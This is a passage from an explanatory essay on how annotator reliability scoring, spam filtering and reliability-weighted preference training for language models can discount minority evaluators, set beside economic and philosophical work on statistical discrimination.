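On the divisive items, the minority evaluator is scored as correct only when they make a mistake. Their log-odds weight falls from 2.94 to 0.75, so one majority evaluator can outvote three from the minority. Both evaluators are equally careful, but in MACE, if careless answers are coin flips, the majority evaluator's score of 0.95 means spamming on 10 per cent of items, and the minority evaluator's score of 0.68 means spamming on 64 per cent.

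The developer in this example never asked about anyone's age, race or politics. The lower weight comes entirely from the pattern of votes, so a developer who refuses to collect group traits can still discount a group's opinions.

The loop can also turn a modest disadvantage into a larger one. Suppose 80 per cent of the pool belongs to the majority and five randomly chosen people judge each post. Assume also, for simplicity, that the developer picks one winning answer per post in each round and gives each person a single accuracy score.

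| Stage | Divisive posts that get the majority's answer | Majority evaluator's score | Minority evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 92% | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| After reweighting | 98% | 0.95 | 0.69 |

With equal votes, the minority's view usually wins on a divisive post when three of the five evaluators are from the minority. The first scores give a minority evaluator a weight of about 1.07 and a majority evaluator about 2.79. Two majority evaluators now outvote those three, and the reversed results lower the minority's scores further. The loop then stops because the new weights don't change any more results. The final score is 0.69 instead of 0.68 because the minority still wins on a few posts where it has four or five of the evaluators.

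Dawid and Skene's error matrix makes the penalty depend on the direction of the disagreement. Suppose the minority is stricter and finds every divisive post offensive, while the majority finds none of them offensive. Suppose also that half of the posts on which the groups agree are offensive. Judged by the majority's standard, a minority evaluator calls 95 per cent of the offensive posts offensive, but also 47 per cent of the inoffensive ones. A minority evaluator's vote of "offensive" then only doubles the odds that a post is offensive, while the same vote from a majority evaluator multiplies them by 19. A minority evaluator's vote of "inoffensive" multiplies the odds that a post is inoffensive by nearly 11. The developer therefore gives much less weight to a minority evaluator's votes of "offensive" than to their votes of "inoffensive".

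A careless evaluator who errs at random on 32 per cent of all posts would also score 0.68. But two careless evaluators agree on only 56.5 per cent of posts, whereas two honest minority evaluators agree on 90.5 per cent. This difference could be used to distinguish dissent from carelessness, but Dawid and Skene's model can't represent it, because the model treats different people's errors as independent once the right answer is fixed.

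### What spam filters remove

Agreement among low scorers doesn't prove that they are sincere, since two people who always click the same button also agree. The spammers who stood out in the study by Fleisig and colleagues, described earlier, answered this way, so they were less random than honest evaluators. The study used two datasets meant to record a range of opinion. In DICES-350, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and the dataset's creators had identified 19 of them as spammers. The other dataset is a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their experience of crowd work, including 40 known spammers.

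The researchers ranked everyone by three common reliability scores and removed people from the bottom up. The scores were MACE, average agreement measured by kappa, and CrowdTruth, which also measures agreement but penalises people less for disagreeing on ambiguous items. Removing nobody already classifies 85 per cent of the people correctly in DICES-350 and 81 per cent in the survey. No filter ever beat that baseline on the survey, while on DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat it slightly, but only when they removed less than a tenth of the pool. They were most accurate when they removed 2 to 4 per cent.

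Fleisig and colleagues then compared each item's average rating in the filtered pool with its average among people known to be honest. On the survey, removing fewer than 5 per cent of people changed little, and removing more pushed the averages apart. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth distorted the averages much faster than the other filters did. All three filters eventually moved the labels further from honest opinion, and they usually reduced the variety of answers too. Since spammers made up 15 and 19 per cent of the two pools, a developer who tried to remove them all would go far beyond the safe range.

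The filters work best on people who answer at random. When the researchers added simulated random clickers, all three filters did better than removing nobody. They did much worse with simulated workers who always gave the most common answer. MACE caught all of these workers in DICES-350, but the other two filters missed them, and all three failed on the survey. The same answer was the most common one for most survey questions, so someone who always gave it looked highly competent.

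A spammer who always gives the same answer can outscore an honest dissenter. If the majority in the earlier example finds three-quarters of posts inoffensive, someone who clicks "inoffensive" every time agrees with it on 75 per cent of posts, compared with 68 per cent for the honest minority evaluator. The full Dawid-Skene matrix would identify the spammer, whose answer never depends on the post, but a filter based on simple agreement would remove the dissenter first.

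The evidence covers only two datasets. Of the 22 considered, most had no record of who the spammers were, or the record had been lost. The known spammers were identified through attention checks and manual review, which can be wrong. The study measured how much variety the filters removed, but not whether some demographic groups lost more members than others.

### One answer for each group

The model in *NUTMEG* extends MACE by giving each group its own right answer to each item. It generates an evaluator's answer in three steps:

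1. Each group receives a true answer to the item, which may be the same as another group's or different.
2. A weighted coin, with a different bias for each evaluator, decides whether that person is answering properly or spamming.
3. An evaluator who answers properly gives their own group's answer, and one who spams answers from habit.

The developer uses the votes to estimate both the answers and each evaluator's competence, which is modeled as the bias of a coin. A minority evaluator who agrees with the rest of the minority now counts as competent, even when the majority disagrees.

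The researchers tested this in a simulation with 500 yes-or-no items and 150 evaluators, randomly split into an 80 per cent majority and a 20 per cent minority. They varied the share of divisive items from none to all, and the average rate of spam from zero to 25 per cent. Each item received five answers. They compared NUTMEG with a majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two related methods.

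The older methods all recovered the majority's answers accurately, but did worse on the minority's as more items became divisive. NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its estimates of evaluators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Both figures are averages that include runs in which the groups disagreed about most or all items, where a method that estimates a single answer per item is bound to do badly. NUTMEG's advantage would presumably be smaller in a dataset with few divisive items.

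For each method, these correlations were about the same among majority and minority evaluators, but MACE may still have scored the two groups unequally. A correlation within a group measures how well the method ranks its members, and it wouldn't change if every member's score were too low by the same amount. The penalty in the 0.68 example would not affect the correlation because it lowers every minority evaluator's score equally.

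NUTMEG needs enough people from each group. In another simulation, a tenth of answers were spam and a fifth of items were divisive. When the minority made up 30 per cent of the pool, NUTMEG recovered 92 per cent of the minority's answers from five evaluators per item. With a minority of 10 per cent, it would have needed more than 15 evaluators per item to do as well, partly because with only five, 59 per cent of items have no minority evaluator.

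For such items, the developer can estimate the missing answer from other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers. If the minority usually agrees with the majority, the developer will estimate that it agrees here too. This fails on divisive items, where the minority's answer matters most. The researchers suggest recruiting enough people from each group instead of just buying more answers, or leaving out estimates for groups with too few people.

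They also tested NUTMEG on real ratings from Pei and Jurgens's dataset, discussed earlier. They converted the five-point ratings to yes or no and trained language models to predict how each demographic group's answers would split. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's answers predicted these splits better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's answers or everyone's raw answers. For offensiveness, the choice of training data made no significant difference.

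The researchers take the offensiveness result to mean that opinions did not vary systematically by group. That is hard to reconcile with Pei and Jurgens, who found significant differences in average offensiveness ratings by race and age. Those differences may have been too small to show up once the ratings were converted to yes or no, or disagreement within each group may have obscured them. The researchers describe most of the examples as highly subjective, which supports the second explanation. People could disagree, for instance, about whether a swear word makes an encouraging remark offensive.

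NUTMEG's main weakness is that it assumes the members of each group agree. The researchers call this a simplification and expect real groups to vary. If 60 per cent of a minority finds a post offensive and 40 per cent does not, NUTMEG estimates a single answer for the minority and treats the rest as spam. A dissenter within the group is then in the same position as the minority evaluator who scored 0.68. The experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that such disagreement is common, since people's demographic traits did little to predict their individual answers.

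An evaluator's estimated competence also depends on which trait the developer uses to form the groups. For the real data, the researchers ran NUTMEG separately for gender, age, race and education. A young Black woman with a degree could therefore give the same answers and look competent when grouped with other women but careless when grouped with other graduates. The researchers suggest grouping people by their answering patterns instead, which would also avoid collecting personal data, but they did not test this.

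In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) train a model to predict each evaluator's own answers without using groups. The model represents each person with a list of numbers learned from their past labels. Evaluators who gave the same answers end up with similar numbers, which helps the model predict the answers of people who labelled only a few texts. On a dataset of tweets, it predicted individual labels better than a model trained only on majority answers, scoring 69.7 against 66.8 out of 100. This method preserves the answers of someone who disagrees with the rest of their group, but it also preserves a careless evaluator's errors, because the model learns to reproduce whatever habits a person has. A developer would still need another way to check whether evaluators were careful.

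### Reliability scores in preference training

Recent methods use the same kind of loop to train language models, with evaluators choosing the better of two responses. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed one such method, renamed RE-PO when it appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2026. It estimates how likely each recorded preference is to match a "collective preference" that nobody observes directly.

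At each step, the model being trained gives a probability *p* that the response an evaluator chose is really the better one. If the evaluator's current reliability is *η* (eta), the confidence in that choice is

*w* = *p·η* / (*p·η* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *η*))

The developer trains the model towards the evaluator's choice with weight *w* and towards the opposite choice with weight 1 − *w*. The evaluator's new reliability is the average confidence in all their choices, and the cycle repeats.

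If the model gives an evaluator's choice a probability of 5 per cent and the evaluator's reliability is 0.95, the confidence in that choice is 0.50, so training toward it and training away from it cancel out. At the same probability but a reliability of 0.68, the confidence is 0.10, and nine-tenths of the weight goes to the response the evaluator rejected. Ordinary weighting would only reduce a dissenter's influence, whereas RE-PO can train the model against the dissenter's answer.

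That is desirable when the label is a mistake. Cao and colleagues give an example in which the instructions asked only for a category number, but the recorded preference was for a response that gave the right number and then rambled through unrelated problems, answering some wrongly. RE-PO gave this preference a confidence of about 4 per cent. But the model may not distinguish a sincere minority preference from a mistake. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate disagreement exists, but say that for an algorithm seeking one set of preferences, "these structured disagreements are functionally equivalent to noise".

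They proved that the loop finds each evaluator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the collective preference. They concede that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. Even when the proof applies, "reliability" means agreement with the collective preference, so a careful evaluator who holds a minority opinion can receive a low score that is correct under that definition.

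On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with reference answers, RE-PO usually improved results. The largest gain was for a small Mistral model, whose win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent. But the data for that result didn't identify the evaluators, so the researchers treated all the labels as if they came from one person. The gain therefore came from treating particular labels as less reliable, not from telling good evaluators from bad.

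Cao and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 evaluators. The win rate rose from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent for a Llama 3 model and from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent for the Mistral one. Most evaluators received high reliability scores, but some received low ones. The researchers describe the low scorers as noisy, but Fleisig and colleagues list MultiPref among the datasets with no verified spammers, so nobody can check from those records whether the low scorers were careless or held unusual views.

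The second method, RGPO, applies Dawid and Skene's model more directly. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate an error matrix for each evaluator, covering three possible answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. They use the matrices to infer the most likely true preference for each comparison and drop the comparisons inferred to be ties. An evaluator's reliability is the average of the three accuracies in the matrix.

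They then make the model learn more from comparisons on which reliable evaluators agree. If the weighted vote is split evenly, the agreement score *s* is 0, and if it is unanimous, *s* is 1. In the main version, the training weight is

½ · (tanh(*s*) + 1)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. A unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable people gets 0.51. A contested comparison that survives the first stage therefore still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

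The first stage has a harsher effect on disagreement because it produces more ties, which are then dropped. A simple unweighted vote left 12 per cent of MultiPref's comparisons tied, while RGPO left 29 per cent. On HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, the share rose from 12 to 32 per cent. Huang and colleagues regard the extra ties as ambiguous cases that would otherwise confuse the model. Some probably are, but a comparison on which people's values conflict can also end in a tie, and dropping it removes both sides' views from training.

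RGPO improved the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.1 and 11.7 points. The largest gain came where standard training had failed badly and made the model worse. On a second benchmark, made up of difficult requests, RGPO did better in ten comparisons and slightly worse in two. In one setting where the researchers tested the stages separately, most of the gain came from re-estimating the preferences and less from the agreement weights.

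As with RE-PO, this may not depend much on identifying reliable people. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each answer, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first as one evaluator, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They argue that these stand-ins still capture real differences, because the positions had different scoring patterns. But a position may combine several people, in which case its score doesn't describe any one of them. On MultiPref, which does identify people, the researchers found that most evaluators with scores below 0.4 had labelled too few items for a stable estimate, so a low score there may only mean that someone was new.

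Neither method has been tested on evaluators known to differ in values. Cao and colleagues checked their reliability estimates by adding artificial noise to copies of a dataset, treating GPT-4o's preferences as the truth. This noise imitates error, whereas a difference in values produces repeated disagreement on particular topics. Huang and colleagues say their inferred preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. They used only helpfulness ratings and did not test whether the summary lost a minority's view.

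The win rates can't settle this either, because they measure how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers. Cao and colleagues obtained similar gains on MultiPref with a second judge, but a model could score well with both judges and still serve a minority of its users worse. A more informative test would adapt NUTMEG's simulation to preference data. The researchers could simulate two groups of equally careful evaluators who prefer different responses on some topics, then train one model with reliability weights and another without. They could then measure how often each model's preferences match each group's on the comparisons where the groups disagree.

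## How wrong estimates about a group arise and persist

A developer can underrate a group even on questions with right answers. Phelps's method of combining a person's score with the group average works only if the average is right, and the developer may have taken that average from a small sample, an older task or common opinion. New evidence will correct some of these mistakes, but others last because a developer who acts on them stops collecting the evidence that would correct them.

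### Dislike, true averages and false beliefs

Economists usually explain discrimination in one of two ways. An employer may dislike a group and treat its members worse whatever their skill, which is called taste-based discrimination. Or the employer may not dislike the group but rely on its true average skill, as in Phelps's model. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) considers a third possibility, that the employer cares only about skill but holds a false belief about the group.

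Economists had rarely considered whether discrimination might stem from false beliefs about a group. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 65 discussed whether dislike or statistical reasoning was the cause, but only 11 discussed whether the beliefs might be false, and 7 tested whether they were.

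People can form a false belief about a group without ill will or even poor reasoning. An employer may know how skilled two groups are overall but not know that mainly the best members of one group apply for the job. A developer who judged evaluators by their country's school results would make the same mistake if the people who sign up for annotation work there are unusually well educated.

### Americans, Indians and a maths test

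Bohren and colleagues recruited 589 people on Mechanical Turk, 392 in the United States and 197 in India, to answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people from the same two countries acted as employers. They saw five sample questions and learned that the average score was 36.95. Each employer then read 20 workers' profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. The profiles gave age, gender, country and details such as a favourite film, but no test score.

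Employers had a financial reason to answer honestly. The researchers picked one of the 20 workers and drew a random price. If the employer's offer was higher than that price, the employer paid the worker the price and earned one cent for each of the worker's correct answers. Employers therefore did best by offering one cent for each correct answer they expected. Afterwards, they estimated each group's average score.

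| Group | Average offer (cents) | True average score | Average score employers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 30.71 | 37.01 | 32.08 |
| Indians | 32.85 | 36.36 | 34.80 |
| Men | 31.90 | 38.30 | 34.04 |
| Women | 30.85 | 34.98 | 32.14 |

Employers offered Indians 2.14 cents more than Americans, although the Americans had scored slightly higher. Employers' expectation that Indians would score 2.72 points higher can account for this. The expected difference in scores was larger than the difference in offers, so any bias employers had apart from their beliefs was against Indians. Someone who saw only the offers and the true scores would have concluded that employers were prejudiced against Americans.

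The researchers then told employers the true averages by gender, country and age, and asked for offers on ten new profiles. The Indian workers' advantage halved, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. In an analysis that compared each employer's own offers and adjusted for the other traits, it fell from 1.99 cents to 0.36. Employers had apparently held a false belief and were willing to revise it when given the true averages.

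The same information made offers to men and women less equal. Employers had underestimated the gender gap in scores. Once they learned its true size, they offered women 1.81 cents less than men, up from 0.81 cents in the same analysis. Correcting a false belief reduces unequal treatment only if the belief exaggerated the difference between the groups.

The employers' stated beliefs are a rough measure of what they thought. Employers had just been told the overall average score, yet they expected both men and women to average well below it, which is impossible. Bohren and colleagues suggest that fear of losing money made them cautious. Employers' estimates for a group also correlated only weakly with their offers to its members (0.10 to 0.15). But paying half the employers for accurate estimates barely changed the estimates, which makes it less likely that employers invented them to justify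 their offers. Some may have changed their later offers because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

Like the customers who filter crowd workers by country, these employers judged unseen workers on a real crowdsourcing platform. They were wrong even about which nationality did better. In the 2012 study of book pages, workers in Asia were less accurate than those in America, so a belief about a nationality that is right for one task may be wrong for another.

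### Why outcomes do not reveal the cause

It is generally hard to tell false beliefs about a group from dislike of it. Suppose a developer estimates each candidate's skill as 0.8 times the person's test score plus 0.2 times the believed average of the person's group, and admits candidates whose estimate reaches a bar. The first group averages 5 and faces a bar of 6, so its members need a score of 6.25. An auditor finds that members of the second group need 6.75 and that the group's true average is 4.5. The following explanations, with numbers from an example by Bohren and colleagues, fit these findings equally well.

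| What the developer believes the second group averages | Bar for the second group | Cause of the higher required score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.0 | A false belief and no dislike |
| 4.5 | 6.3 | A true belief and some dislike |
| 5.0 | 6.4 | Dislike alone, partly hidden by too favourable a belief |

The auditor can rule out a developer with accurate beliefs and no dislike, because that developer would require a score of only about 6.4. But knowing how well the groups perform doesn't help the auditor choose between the rows. An auditor who assumes that the developer's beliefs are accurate will pick the middle row, and may accuse the developer of prejudice when the developer has only made a mistake.

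In the published version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues (2025) outline three ways to find the cause. Researchers can ask decision-makers what they believe, correct the beliefs and see whether behaviour changes, or vary how much evidence decision-makers have about each person. With ten times as much test evidence, the group average would hardly matter, so the developer in the first row would require a score of about 6.1, while the one in the last row would still require 6.4. The extra evidence has to be of the same kind, because a developer might also believe that a degree, for example, reveals more about members of one group than another.

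Correcting beliefs with measured outcomes works only if the measurements are fair. Bohren and colleagues cite research on speeding in which police officers were more likely to reduce the speed they recorded for a white driver than for a minority driver, so the official records misstate the difference between the groups. Similarly, a developer who tried to correct customers' beliefs with accuracy figures based on a biased answer key would spread a new false belief.

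Explaining the theory of statistical discrimination may also encourage people to discriminate. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *How we talk about discrimination affects discriminatory behaviours* describes a survey experiment in which people who read about the theory came to believe more strongly in stereotypes and discriminated more by gender in a hiring simulation. The effects were weaker when people also read a critical commentary.

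### A belief that makes itself true

In the examples so far, a group's skill is the same whatever anyone believes about it. Arrow (1971), in *The Theory of Discrimination*, which appeared in its best-known form in 1973, argued that a belief can change the skill. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, set out the reasoning. An employer pays a cost *r* to find out whether a worker can do a skilled job. If a share *π* of the worker's group is skilled, competition between employers sets the skilled wage at

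value of a skilled worker's output − *r*/*π*

When a group has fewer skilled workers, employers pay for more tests to find one and offer the group lower wages. Lower wages make training less worthwhile, so fewer members of the group train. Two groups with the same abilities can therefore end up with different shares of skilled workers, with employers estimating both shares correctly.

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) develops the idea for a case in which everyone in the same job earns the same, but employers may promote one group more readily. Workers first decide whether to train, then take a test. Employers see each worker's result and group before deciding whom to promote.

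Suppose promotion is worth 1 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. Trained workers pass the test 40 per cent of the time, untrained workers fail it 80 per cent of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains 1 by promoting a trained worker and loses 3 by promoting an untrained one, so promoting a worker with an unclear result is justified only if that worker is at least 75 per cent likely to have trained.

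| | Employers expect 80% of the group to be trained | Employers expect 40% to be trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone with an unclear result is trained | 92% | 67% |
| Do employers promote on an unclear result? | Yes | No |
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion without training | 20% | 0% |
| What training is worth to a worker | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of the group that trains | 80% | 40% |

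Both beliefs are self-fulfilling. The employers in the right-hand column are correct that only 40 per cent of the group is trained, but they would be wrong to infer that its members are less able or less willing to learn. These employers also earn less from this group, an average of 0.16 per worker compared with 0.68 from the other. No employer can change this alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

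A quota may make matters worse. Suppose employers must promote both groups at the same rate, and the less trained group makes up less than about 19 per cent of the workforce. Employers then lose least by promoting some members of that group who failed the test, rather than turning away good candidates from the larger group. This gives members of the smaller group less reason to train, because they may well be promoted anyway. With these numbers, the share of them who train settles at 20 per cent, half what it was before the quota.

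Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. They show that under other conditions, such as when the test reveals little about who has trained, a quota leads both groups to train at the same rate. Employers then expect the same of both, and the difference does not return when the quota ends. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) reports a laboratory test of the model. The experiment easily reproduced the good outcome but not the patronising one, because participants trained more than the theory predicted.

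### Whether evaluators would respond

An estimate of evaluators' reliability can be self-fulfilling only if they can improve through effort and notice that effort pays them less. Weighting their votes by estimated reliability probably wouldn't make the estimate self-fulfilling on its own. Developers have little reason to reveal the weights, and two people who earn the same per item have the same reason to work carefully, even if one person's vote counts four times as much as the other's.

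Evaluators notice when better-paid tasks never appear, or when a qualification test is closed to their country. Someone who can't get medical tasks has no reason to study the guidelines for them, and would probably do worse than others if the developer later opened those tasks. The effect should be strongest for skills that people learn for the job, and weaker for skills such as reading a second language, which one platform's task offers are unlikely to change.

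People may also respond to a harsh standard by leaving. If weaker workers leave first, as Hata and colleagues found, the group's average would rise, which would be evidence against the low estimate. If the most skilled leave first because they have better offers elsewhere, the average would fall and the estimate would come true. Coate and Loury's model doesn't include the choice to leave, so it can't predict which would happen.

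A large platform has more power to break the cycle than the employers in the model. Coate and Loury note that an employer who understood how its workers respond could try different promotion standards. They also consider the simplest remedy, treating equal test results equally, but reject it as public policy because a regulator rarely sees everything an employer relied on. But a developer who selects evaluators by formula knows every input.

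In the numerical example, equal treatment would work if the less trained group made up a tenth of the pool. Overall, 76 per cent of workers would be trained, so employers would promote everyone with an unclear result, and the less trained group would gain as much from training as the other group. If the less trained group made up more than three-quarters of the pool, fewer than half of all workers would be trained, and employers treating both groups equally would apply the harsher standard to everyone.

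### A small group that nobody measures again

Bad luck alone can create a lasting error when a sample is small. Suppose everyone in two groups is right 80 per cent of the time, and a developer gives ten gold items each to 20 members of the large group and two members of the small one. The small group has about a one in five chance of scoring 70 per cent or less, while the large group's chance is less than one in a thousand. If the developer then sends all the work to the group with the better score, an underestimate of the small group is never corrected. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, which the developer would correct after giving the small group work and seeing the results.

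Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, analyse this problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines and learns only about the ones played. In their model, firms take turns hiring one worker each from a new set of candidates. They see every candidate's characteristics, such as test results or references, but learn the skill of only the person hired. All firms share these records and use them to estimate, separately for each group, how characteristics relate to skill. The model assumes that no firm is prejudiced and that the groups are identical.

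The researchers measure the cost of ignorance by regret, which is the total over all hires of

expected skill of the best candidate − expected skill of the candidate hired

where expected skill is what a firm would predict if it knew the true relationship between characteristics and skill.

If each firm sees one candidate from each group, the total loss, or regret, grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of hires, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero. Firms still hire some candidates from an underrated group, because the other candidate sometimes looks worse, and each hire improves the estimate of that group.

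This correction can fail when the groups are unequal in size. Komiyama and Noda consider one minority candidate competing with more than log₂ *N* majority candidates, where *N* is the number of hires. For 1,000 hires, ten majority candidates are enough. At least one of them nearly always looks good, so firms may never again hire from a minority group they have once underrated, which the researchers call perpetual underestimation. They prove that its probability does not quickly approach zero as hires accumulate, and that expected regret then grows roughly in proportion to the number of hires. In their simulations, perpetual underestimation was rare when the groups were equal in size and became more frequent as the majority grew.

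The error depends on firms estimating each group separately. Since the groups in the model are identical, a firm that pooled its records would have plenty of data about everyone. Komiyama and Noda defend separate estimates by arguing that the same reference or exam score can mean different things for different groups. A developer with no evidence of such a difference can avoid the error by leaving group membership out of the formula.

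### Paying for exploration

The usual remedy in bandit problems is exploration, sometimes choosing an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. Firms in the model are unwilling to explore because each hires only once, so only later firms would benefit from what it learns. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a subsidy equal to the difference between a candidate's estimated skill and the highest skill that is still plausible given the data. If the estimate is 70 but there are so few records that the true figure could be 85, the firm receives 15 for hiring that person. This keeps regret to roughly the square root of the number of hires, even when the groups are unequal.

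One drawback is that the subsidy never ends, because some uncertainty always remains. The researchers' "hybrid" version stops the subsidy once uncertainty falls below a threshold. By then, there are enough data for ordinary variation among candidates to keep the learning going. Regret grows at about the same rate as with the permanent subsidy, and total spending hardly rises with the number of hires. A higher threshold ends the subsidy sooner but allows more hiring mistakes.

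Komiyama and Noda also analyse the Rooney Rule, which comes from American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In their version, each firm interviews two people and learns something extra about both. An underrated candidate can then win the job by doing well in the interview. The rule prevents minority candidates from being underestimated forever, but it may work very slowly if firms learn little from interviews.

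The Rooney Rule also has a lasting drawback. When the majority group is much larger, the two best candidates will often both belong to it, and the reserved place excludes one of them. This loss continues even after firms have learned everything about both groups, so regret grows in proportion to the number of hires. In the simulations, a permanent Rooney Rule produced more regret than no policy. Using the rule for the first 100 hires and then dropping it produced less regret and fairer hiring.

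Komiyama and Noda's case for temporary measures depends on workers' skill being fixed, so that firms lack only data about it. In Coate and Loury's model, workers' skill responds to how employers treat them, and a quota may have to be permanent to protect the group's gains. When the mistaken beliefs are held by people, it also matters how long a measure lasts. Komiyama and Noda cite a laboratory experiment in which the benefits of affirmative action were short-lived if the policy ended before participants had changed their minds.

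A developer who keeps collecting labels is in a better position than these firms. It benefits from what it learns, so it needs no subsidy. It can also test people without adding their answers to the training data, whereas the firms must hire a worker to learn about them. At Awwad's rate of two-thirds of a cent per answer, giving 50 existing gold items to each of 20 people from an excluded group would cost less than $7. However, this test is impossible on tasks without gold items.

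### Which errors a developer can discover

A developer that excludes a group gets no more evidence about it. Under Li, Zhao and Fuxman's procedure, for example, a group that did badly in the first test by chance gets no opportunity to do better. The developer can't detect the mistake from the final labels either, because they may be good even if the excluded group could have produced equally good ones.

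Task assignment can hide an error in a way that is harder to notice, because the developer still receives answers from the group. A developer who sends a group only simple sentiment tasks will learn how its members judge sentiment but not how they judge medical advice. To find out, the developer would have to assign some medical items at random or include them as gold items in everyone's work.

With weighting, everyone still answers the same items, so the developer can keep comparing the groups. Whether this corrects a wrong estimate depends on what the developer compares the answers with. Suppose a developer believes that a group averages 70 per cent accuracy and gives this belief as much weight as 20 gold items. One member is right 85 per cent of the time but agrees with the majority on only 65 per cent of items, because many posts use a dialect that this person understands and most others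 misread.

After 200 gold items with correct answers, the estimate for this person would be about 84 per cent. After 200 items scored by consensus, it would be about 65 per cent, lower than the false belief the developer started with. Scoring more items by consensus would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Gold items would produce the same error if their answers came from a crowd vote.

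## Whether an accurate group estimate can wrong the evaluator

Suppose a developer has avoided every error described so far. The gold items have correct answers, and the group averages are accurate and up to date. Ana and Ben, the evaluators from the earlier example, each get 18 of 20 gold items right. Because Ana's group averages 85 per cent and Ben's 75, the developer estimates Ana's accuracy at 87.5 per cent and Ben's at 82.5, and gives Ana's vote about 25 per cent more weight than Ben's.

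Ben can complain that he counts for less than Ana although he did exactly as well. But Ana could complain if the developer ignored groups. Both would then get an estimate of 85.7 per cent, although people with their record are right 87.5 per cent of the time in her group and 82.5 per cent in his. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that a scoring procedure treats groups fairly if its predictions are equally reliable for each. Using the group averages seems to meet that test better. Hinsch adds two requirements of justice that concern results: the burden on each person must be proportionate, and the procedure must fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens across society.

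Real people have been in Ben's position with much more at stake. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, describes the US National Football League's settlement with more than 20,000 former players over concussions. Players who claimed compensation took cognitive tests, and assessors compared each result with the normal range for the player's race. Average scores were lower for Black people, so a score that counted as impaired for a white player could count as normal for a Black player. Black players therefore needed more serious impairments to receive payments of six or seven figures. In 2021, the league announced that it intended to end the practice.

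### The claim to be treated as an individual

Ben could put his complaint like this:

1. The developer ought to treat each evaluator as an individual.
2. A developer who gives Ben less weight than Ana because of his group, when their records are the same, does not treat him as an individual.
3. The developer therefore wrongs him.

Few people reject the first premise, but philosophers disagree about what it requires. It is too strict if it means never judging anyone by group membership. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and expects help from a stranger in an official-looking uniform. The child does nothing wrong in judging the stranger by group membership.

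Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argues that nobody can avoid generalising. According to *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it*, a Times Higher Education review of his book on profiling, he holds that even eyewitness evidence counts only because of statistical generalisations about how reliable such evidence is. Likewise, Ben's 18 right answers predict how well he will judge the next item only because people who do well on gold items usually do well afterwards. In effect, the developer has placed him in the group of people who scored 18 out of 20.

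Ben can reply that he produced his record himself, by reading carefully, whereas other people produced his group's average. This difference might matter because, according to Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, the morally important part of being an individual is autonomy, the capacity to shape one's own life. On this view, a decision-maker who respects someone's autonomy must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of how that person has used it, and must not predict their choices in a way that denies their ability to choose. A developer who saw Ben's results and ignored them would breach the first condition, and one who assumed that people like Ben are bound to be careless would breach the second.

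But Eidelson's account does not support Ben's second premise. Although it may require a decision-maker to include certain facts, it "never requires excluding true and relevant facts from consideration". The developer has included Ben's record, which makes up half of his estimate. If the evidence supports that share, the developer has met the condition.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another philosopher, reaches the same result more directly. On his definition, which Beeghly quotes, treating people as individuals means using all relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. A developer who knew the group averages and left them out would then fail to treat Ana and Ben as individuals.

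Both accounts support Ben's complaint more strongly if the developer has not tested him. The developer could learn as much about Ben from five gold items, which would cost a few cents, as from his group. A developer who turns him away on the group average alone has therefore ignored better evidence that was reasonably available. That claim is weaker if each item takes an hour of a physician's time.

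Using all the available information may still not be enough to treat someone well. Beeghly describes a man whose sect has taught him that gay people are degenerate and has kept other information from him. He sees a protest from a bus and judges the protesters by what he was taught. The more isolated he is, the less information is reasonably available to him, and the more easily he satisfies Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. Beeghly still thinks the man wrongs the protesters.

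Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, find both accounts unsatisfactory. They agree with Eidelson that Lippert-Rasmussen's definition amounts to a general duty to be careful with evidence. They object to Eidelson's own account because someone who wrongfully locks a person up violates that person's autonomy without necessarily disregarding their individuality. They propose that treating people as individuals means recognising them as agents, whose own beliefs and intentions explain what they do. Judging a person by a social category alone does not do this, but Ben's developer also uses evidence of the person's own conduct, which seems to be enough.

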